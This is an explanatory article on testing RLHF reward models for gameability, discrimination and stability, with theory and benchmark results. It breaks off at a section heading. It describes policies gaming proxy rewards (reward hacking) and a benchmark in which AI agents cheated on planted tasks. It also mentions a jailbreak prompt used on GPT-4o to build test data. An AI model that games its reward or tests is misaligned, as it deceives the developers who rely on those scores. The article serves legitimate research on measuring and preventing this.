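# Evaluating reward models: how easily they are gamed, how well they discriminate, how stable they are

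## What a reward model does and three ways its scores can fail

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's judgements. People compare a limited number of answers, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. Its scores then replace human judgements during training, when the language model being trained, called the policy, produces far more answers than anyone could read. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, so it can learn bad habits from errors in the scores.

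Researchers test reward models for three faults in particular: scores that rise without any improvement in the answer, scores that do not separate better answers from worse ones, and scores that change for irrelevant reasons. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often test the answer without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats such checks as a complement to RLHF because they measure correctness but not helpfulness, safety or tone.

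### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Researchers use comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sped this up by having each labeller rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them all together, so they trained on all the pairs from each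 prompt at once.

These labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove the last layer, which would have predicted the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit the whole thing to the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, with y_w for the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l for the other. The formula gives the probability of that preference:

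$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin. If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the margin is 1.0, and the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A margin of zero gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second.

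The formula uses only the margin between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared many reward models, and set the average score of the untrained policy to zero instead. Every test that reports how far a score moved has a similar problem, because a shift of 0.8 is large for a reward model whose typical margin is 1 and trivial for one whose typical margin is 20.

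The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% on other labellers. Humans agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would. But accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 3.

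A scalar reward model returns only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a score or a preference, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses this critique to distinguish the two types. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which requires labels for each step. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) lists three sources for these labels: people, other models, and simulations that estimate how good a step is.

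### Training a policy on the scores

The training loop is simple in outline. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the classic systems that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Many small updates can still carry the policy a long way from where it started, into kinds of text that no labeller ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the score:

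$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_start is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, that answer's score drops by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to those on which they trained the reward model.

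Best-of-n uses the scores without any training. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. It is easy to set up, and experimenters like it because they can increase the pressure on the reward model by raising n. The drift for best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which still gives a drift of only about 10.

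Either way, the proxy reward, the score that the developers actually optimise, goes up. To find out whether the answers have improved, they need a gold reward, a better measure of quality to check the proxy against. The Reddit study used the judgement of human labellers. Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay people for them, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

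At first the proxy and gold rewards usually rise together. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with an early version of their reward model when they trained a series of policies with different penalty strengths. Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better than before. As optimisation grew stronger, they liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Gao and colleagues later fitted curves to this rise and fall.

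The related term reward hacking describes a policy earning a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In language models the results are often mundane, such as the repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers that Liu and colleagues mention. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition doesn't specify how poor the performance must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold by comparison with a base policy. In a driving example, a policy that maximises the proxy counts as hacking because it earns less true reward than typical human driving.

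### Four answers to one question

An invented example shows how the three properties differ. A reward model scores four answers to the prompt "Does water boil at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain?"

| | Answer | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower. Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature. | Good | 2.0 |
| B | It boils at a lower temperature, because there is less air pressure higher up. | As good as A | 1.2 |
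| C | Higher. Water needs more heat to boil in thin air. | Wrong | 0.5 |
| D | Great question! Higher. Water needs more heat to boil in thin air, as many careful experiments have confirmed. I hope this thorough explanation helps! | Wrong, with invented support | 2.4 |

Comparing A with C tests discrimination, which is how reliably a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one. Here the model scores A 1.5 higher than C, and it also scores B above C. Specificity is how reliably a model gives equally good answers equal scores, within a stated tolerance. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves that a model with perfect "discriminative ability" can still be highly "oversensitive", meaning that it gives different scores to answers of the same quality.

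Comparing A with B tests stability, which is how little scores or rankings change when something irrelevant to quality changes. The two answers have the same content in different words, but the score drops by 0.8, more than half the distance between a right answer and a wrong one. Other irrelevant changes are running the model at a different numerical precision and simply running it again. Rerunning matters most for generative reward models, since many of them sample a new written judgement each time. The same pair can also test specificity, which covers any two answers of equal merit, including two poems with no lines in common, whereas a stability test starts from a single case and changes something irrelevant.

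Gameability is how much changes that don't improve an answer can raise its score, and lower is better. D pads C with a compliment, a closing courtesy and a false appeal to experiments, which make the answer worse but raise its score by 1.9. D now outscores the good answers too, but gameability does not depend on that. If D had scored only 1.1, below both A and B, the padding would still have raised the score of a worse answer.

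Whether pairwise accuracy reveals the problem depends on which pairs are in the test set. A test set made from A, B and C has two pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The reward model ranks both correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Adding D brings the number of such pairs to five, but the model still ranks only two correctly, so its accuracy falls to 40%. Best-of-n over these four answers would return D. Reinforcement learning would make compliments and invented evidence more common in everything the policy writes.

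Stability and gameability are less distinct than they look in the table. Rewording B as A raises the score by 0.8 without improving the answer, and if the same phrasing worked across many prompts, a policy could learn to use it. A stability test measures score movement in either direction after changes chosen because they shouldn't matter, while a gameability test looks for increases and often searches for the change that produces the largest one. Random variation between repeat runs is instability that gives the policy no trick to learn, although *AgentOmnia* (2026) points out that it adds noise to the training signal and so makes policy updates less steady. A reward model that gave every answer a score of 1.0 would be perfectly stable and impossible to game, but useless because it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

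Stiennon and colleagues ran small tests like these on their summaries. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, and the larger reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, while a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. These results show that it discriminated well on fine details. But where the improving edit also made the summary shorter, the model was right only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so it was overrating longer summaries. The trained policies did write longer summaries, but length explained only part of their success. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written references by roughly 5 points, to about 65%.

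### What the three names leave out

Gameability is a property of the reward model, and a tester can measure it with a list of doctored answers and no policy. It differs from how readily a policy cheats when it gets the chance. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by planting opportunities for it in tasks for nine AI agents, and found overall rates from 11.2% to 77.9%. A policy may never find the flaw in a very gameable reward model, and an agent may copy a hidden answer key in a task that involves no reward model.

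Gameability, discrimination and stability are descriptive names, not standard terms. "Robustness" is the word most likely to mislead. *HARVE* (2026) defines robustness to reward hacking as the share of pairs in which a good answer outscores a hacked one, with ties counted as failures. This is in effect pairwise accuracy on pairs designed to fool the reward model, like A and D in the example above. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), on process reward models for mathematics, uses robustness for a family of tests. One of them, "style invariance", corresponds to stability under rewording. Another, "logic sensitivity", is close to discrimination but stricter, because the score must fall substantially when the reasoning goes wrong, whereas pairwise accuracy requires only that it fall. AgentOmnia's "scoring consistency" covers only stability under repeated scoring, so a reward model could do perfectly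 on it and still give A and B very different scores.

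## Theory: why ranking answers correctly is not enough

Pairwise accuracy reflects neither the size of the margins nor which answers the policy actually writes, and both matter once training starts. Even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, a policy can improve very slowly, or one policy can improve quickly and another hardly at all.

### Two reward models with perfect accuracy

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, a good one and a bad one. Each answer has a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits θ₁ and θ₂ into probabilities:

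$$\pi_1 = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}, \qquad \pi_2 = 1-\pi_1$$

Equal logits give each answer a probability of 0.5. Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, change each logit in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the policy's average score V rises as that logit rises. For a softmax policy the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - V), \qquad V = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

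So training raises the logit of an answer that scores above the average, and raises it faster if the policy already gives that answer often.

Suppose one reward model scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have 100% accuracy, and the average score is 0.5 in both cases. The gradient on the good answer's logit is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under the second, which is 40 times as large. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no drift penalty, the good answer reaches a probability of 90% after about 3,300 updates under the first model and about 80 under the second.

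The gradient also depends on the starting policy. If the policy gives the good answer only 1% of the time, the gradient under the 0.9/0.1 model drops from 0.2 to about 0.008, even though the scores are the same.

In this toy case, a developer could remove the difference by multiplying the first model's scores by 40. That doesn't work for a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others, because a single multiplier scales the scores on every prompt by the same factor.

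### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theory. Their central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt x. It equals half the average squared margin between two answers drawn independently from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

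In the example above, the variance is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second. The second model's variance falls to about 0.006 under the policy that gives the good answer 1% of the time.

The main theorem concerns the time t_γ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by some amount γ. If π₀ is the starting policy, then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

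The Ω means "at least some constant times", so the minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, and it covers policies that write an answer one token at a time, as real language models do. The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives are then small too, so the gradient can't suddenly grow.

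The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular variance, such as 0.2, is too low, because its hidden constant depends on γ, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and the network itself. It also gives only a lower bound on training time, so although low variance guarantees slow training, training can still be slow when variance is high.

Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate logit for every complete answer. In the first, training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, while training with a model that has almost no accuracy raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and low scores, in a scrambled order, to everything else. With 1,000 possible answers,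 only 0.2% of all pairs include that good answer, so accuracy can be that low. The policy still improves because the only high score goes to a good answer. These constructions are extreme. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models raise the gold reward quickly and others don't, but they don't claim that accurate reward models work badly in general.

The other theorem explains why a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. Suppose two different answers, p and q, are both good. Reward model P scores p at 1 and everything else at −1, and reward model Q does the same for q. A policy that writes p 20% of the time and q once in 10,000 attempts has a reward variance of 0.64 under P and 0.0004 under Q, so it learns quickly from P and hardly at all from Q. A policy with those frequencies swapped learns quickly from Q and hardly at all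 from P. A leaderboard that ranks P and Q without considering the policy must therefore be wrong for one of these two policies.

Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the model's margins.

### How well variance predicted training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs were on-policy, meaning that the policy had written both answers. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but nearly erases the margins on those prompts.

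To put the reward models on one scale, the team sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. The average reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts, and a policy can't learn from that part because it doesn't choose the prompts.

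| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken gold reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. More surprisingly, one of the proxies beat the unshrunk gold reward for the first couple of epochs, even though the gold reward was also the measure of true quality. The advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

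Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch, while accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. But six reward models are very few, and one of them was built to be accurate and useless. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with success.

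The appendix results are weaker. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the correlation between variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.41, and with a different gold reward it was 0.39. It dropped to 0.26 when the team fine-tuned the policy on the same data as the reward models. This left the five proxies with similar variances, so there was little difference for the measure to detect. The average of variance and accuracy had correlations of 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29 with the rise in gold reward in those three set-ups. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward much more reliably, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

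That gap makes sense because variance measures how strongly a reward model pushes the policy, regardless of whether the direction is right. A test with four public reward models shows the same thing. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, but the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. Among the other three, the best choice depended on the policy.

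### Does normalising the scores remove the problem?

There is an obvious objection to all this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most widely used algorithms for training language models, rescales the scores for each prompt. It samples a group of n answers and replaces each score with an advantage, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write as

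$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Applying this to a group with one good and one bad answer from the earlier example turns scores of 0.51 and 0.49 into +1 and −1. It does the same to scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which removes the fortyfold difference between the two score gaps.

The objection also applies to the most striking experiment, the one with the shrunken gold reward. Multiplying the scores on a prompt by 0.001 has no effect under GRPO, because the factor cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so training with GRPO on the shrunken reward should work about as well as training on the original. Razin and colleagues ran that experiment with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with those of the other sampled answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They reran the experiments on the public reward models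 with GRPO, but not the one on the shrunken reward. They also tried a second way of normalising, but like the first, it used one divisor for each reward model instead of one for each prompt.

Small margins therefore don't necessarily slow training under GRPO. But dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies noise along with the signal. Suppose every score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. With true scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this is harmless. With 0.51 and 0.49, the bad answer comes out ahead about 8% of the time, and GRPO then pushes the policy in the wrong direction at full strength. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the normalised gradient, which grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. Going from the first pair of scores to the second reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.0001, which raises the bound by a factor of 1,600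 if nothing else changes.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes this problem in a document search system. Sampling noise in the rewards was only about 10⁻⁵, but when all the answers in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO scaled that noise up to 1 and training failed. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixed the problem. Li and colleagues also dropped the division, because it amplifies noise in "dense" rewards such as the continuous scores of a reward model. A reward model that is oversensitive to differences between equally good answers produces this kind of meaningless spread, even if it gives identical scores on every repeat run.

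Theorists disagree about whether the division is a mistake. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proves that under mild conditions the division speeds up convergence by adapting the update to each prompt. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the results of the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a popular variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps the group mean but drops the divisor, so the margins between rewards affect training for developers who use it.

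Normalisation also doesn't help a policy learn from answers it never samples. Reward model Q, for example, rewards only answer q. If a policy writes q once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers includes it 0.08% of the time. In every other group, all eight scores are equal and the gradient is zero. A policy that writes q 20% of the time gets a useful group 83% of the time. The result that different policies need different reward models therefore still holds despite the objection, but the result about small margins becomes one about margins relative to noise.

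### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Reward variance summarises all the scores in one number. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines individual mistakes. It finds that when the proxy gives one answer the wrong score, the damage to the gold reward depends on the answer's score relative to the policy's average and on how often the policy generates that answer.

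| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|
| A bad answer outscores the best answer | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A bad answer gets a middling score, and the policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful: can stall training around the bad answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
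| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can be beneficial |

Most of this follows from the gradient formula π(r − V). The gradient is negative for any answer that scores below the average, whether its score is slightly or very wrong, and tiny for any answer with a tiny probability. However, the guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly with longer training, because the maximum probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-n with a large n gives no such protection, because drawing many samples makes it more likely to find and select a rare answer with a high score.

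The beneficial error is less intuitive. Suppose a policy has three possible answers. The best has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.70, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.29. The average gold reward is 0.28. If training uses the gold reward, the gradient for each answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.007 for the best answer and 0.70 × 0.52 = 0.36 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit grows about 50 times as fast, and the best answer's probability falls.

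If the proxy instead mistakenly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.98, the gradient is positive only for the best answer, and its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough initially, but the guaranteed saving is modest relative to the total training time. If p is the best answer's initial probability, the proven minimum time with the gold reward grows as p^(−14/13), while the maximum with the mistaken proxy grows as 1/p. For a probability of one in a million, the two differ by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants.

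The example also shows a limit of reward variance as a measure. At the start, the variance is 0.67 under the gold reward and only 0.04 under the mistaken proxy, yet training gets stuck under the gold reward. Shang and colleagues point out that this happens because the variance collapses later in training, once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer.

The proof assumes that training on one answer has no direct effect on the logit of another. In a real network, making one answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too, so if the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, giving it a decent score may lead the policy to the best one. For example, if the task is to write a proof, rewarding a partly correct one might help the policy find a complete one, or might reinforce a habit that keeps the policy from finding it.

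The team saw this effect in training with GRPO, so normalisation doesn't remove it. They gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting constraints and rewarded it with either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the model could learn that one and neglect the other under the half-point reward, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints with half points despite a large initial gap in difficulty, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

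### Harm-aware accuracy

For a learned reward model, nobody knows the gold reward of every answer, so a tester can't sort its errors into the five classes. But one benign class is easy to recognise, because it depends only on the proxy's scores. Shang and colleagues use it to adjust accuracy. Each test example in the set S has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and K rejected answers y₁⁻ to y_K⁻. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if y⁺ outscores every rejected answer. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected answer scores below V̄(x), the average score of a sample of the policy's own answers:

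$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\}\Big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, while the policy's average reward is 0.7. The ranking is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake, because both answers score below the average and training makes both less likely. If the average is 0.3 instead, training makes the rejected answer more likely, and the mistake counts.

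The measure can overrate a reward model because it doesn't penalize scoring the preferred answer below the policy's average, which does real damage when that answer is the best one available. A reward model would even get 100% if it ranked every pair backwards, as long as all the rejected answers scored below that average.

To test whether the adjustment helps, Shang and colleagues trained four policies: the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 instruction models, OLMo-2-1B-SFT and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 public reward models, using UltraFeedback prompts and again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. For each policy, they computed the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in gold reward. They also computed regret, the percentage of the best achievable rise that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

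Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and lower regret than ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar on a second set of prompts, with a different gold reward, and with a GPT model judging the trained policies. Weighting the test examples by how likely the policy was to write the answers didn't consistently help.

The correlations were still poor. No accuracy measure reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models per policy, a rank correlation below 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence supports only a modest improvement over a weak predictor, not a dependable way to choose a reward model. The correlations may be poor partly because rankings contain too little information about the gold reward, however one counts the errors. The test data also matters, since accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted training results markedly worse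 than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did.

### Measuring the loss of true reward

A tester can compute variance and harm-aware accuracy before training as forecasts, while normalised drop height measures the damage afterwards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced normalised drop height to quantify Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

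The calculation starts by rescaling the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 1. If those two policies earn 10 and 60, for example, one that earns 43 gets 0.66. The experimenter then trains policies on the proxy under increasing optimisation pressure λ, which runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 training maximises the proxy without restraint. Writing J(π_λ) for the rescaled true reward of the policy trained at pressure λ, the drop height is

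$$\mathrm{NDH} = \max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} J(\pi_\lambda) - J(\pi_1)$$

The paper's printed definition subtracts in the opposite order but counts drops as positive, as this version does. An invented curve shows how it works:

| Optimisation pressure λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

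The true reward peaks at 0.66 and ends at 0.45, so the drop height is 0.21. The final policy is still slightly better than the initial one, but drop height doesn't reflect this because it only compares the end of training with the peak. A curve that never falls has a drop height of 0, even if it rises little.

Karwowski and colleagues computed the drop for 30,400 combinations of settings in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds with up to 512 states. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one in different proportions. The true reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on the environments and mixtures they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often reward models for language models fail.

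To compute this measure, the experimenter must know the true reward of every policy on the curve, as well as the lowest and highest true reward that any policy could achieve. A computer can calculate these exactly in a small grid world, but nobody can for a language model, so a gold reward model or human judges have to stand in for the true reward. They can show that quality fell after a certain checkpoint, but they can't establish the lowest and highest possible values. The practical alternative is to report the unscaled drop in gold reward, which is comparable only between runs that use the same gold reward. An experimenter who checks too few points on the curve may also miss the peak and underestimate the drop.

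### Assumptions and practical measurements

The proofs assume exact gradients and very small learning rates, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The results on types of error cover one prompt at a time, so they leave out how learning on one prompt changes answers to others. The language-model experiments use policies of at most about 3 billion parameters, and their gold reward is itself a reward model, so a proxy might share its faults.

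Within those limits, the theory favours testing a reward model on the policy's own answers to the prompts it will train on. The procedure of Razin and colleagues, which samples 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, takes little compute compared with a training run. It gives the reward variance within each prompt and the policy's average score, which is needed to calculate harm-aware accuracy. If a gold reward or human judges also rank the same answers, it gives on-policy accuracy too. Developers who use GRPO with its divisor should compare the spread within each prompt with the spread from scoring the same answer repeatedly or in different words, because the algorithm enlarges both. These measurements describe the policy at one moment, and the variance can collapse halfway through a run, so developers need to repeat them on fresh samples as training proceeds.

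## Labelled comparisons: measuring discrimination

A developer who has already chosen a policy can test a reward model on that policy's answers. To compare reward models more generally, researchers use fixed sets of answers labelled better or worse, and count how often a reward model's scores agree with the labels. The result depends heavily on where the worse answers come from. Many early test sets paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. Such pairs are easy to produce, but a reward model can rank them correctly by recognising the strong model's style, whether or not it detects mistakes.

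### Small errors and attractive formatting

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes most of that shortcut by having GPT-4o write both answers. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer attributes this to quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a public reward model, scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

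The team made the wrong answers differently in each domain. For chat, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For maths and programming, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used known answers and unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, the better answer is a helpful one if the prompt only sounds alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and a refusal if the prompt is really harmful. The harmful answers came from an uncensored Llama model, so the two answers in those pairs do come from different models.

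GPT-4o then rewrote the answers, so that each one exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing three right versions with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. These are the chat results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, as the share of comparisons in which the right answer scored higher:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
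|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Right, detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

On the diagonal of this table, both answers have the same style, and the average, called normal accuracy, is 72.1%. Below the diagonal, the right answer is longer or better formatted, and the average, called easy accuracy, is 93.3%. Above the diagonal, the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, and the average, called hard accuracy, is 18.6%. This reward model almost never scored a concise correct answer above a long, formatted one with a mistake in it.

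Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in October 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average accuracy, 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, in which the correct answer is the plainer one. On hard comparisons in maths and programming, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%. The overall average can also hide the direction of a bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones, so it did better when the correct answer was plainer.

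Scores have risen a lot since then. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) reports that a new Skywork model reached 96% in July 2025, when the previous best was 86%. Wang doubts that all of this rise is real, for reasons discussed below.

Hard accuracy rests on the assumption that one mistake outweighs any amount of extra detail. This assumption is reasonable for a wrong sum or a program that fails its tests. It is less obvious for chat, where a reader might prefer three useful paragraphs with one small mistake to a single correct sentence.

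Liu and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict training results. They compared policies trained with PPO on four reward models in maths, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But it is based on only twelve data points, and the team used hard accuracy for maths and safety and normal accuracy for programming. They made this exception because code tends to come in a uniform style, but freedom to choose the measure for each domain makes a high correlation easier to get.

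### One correct answer among four

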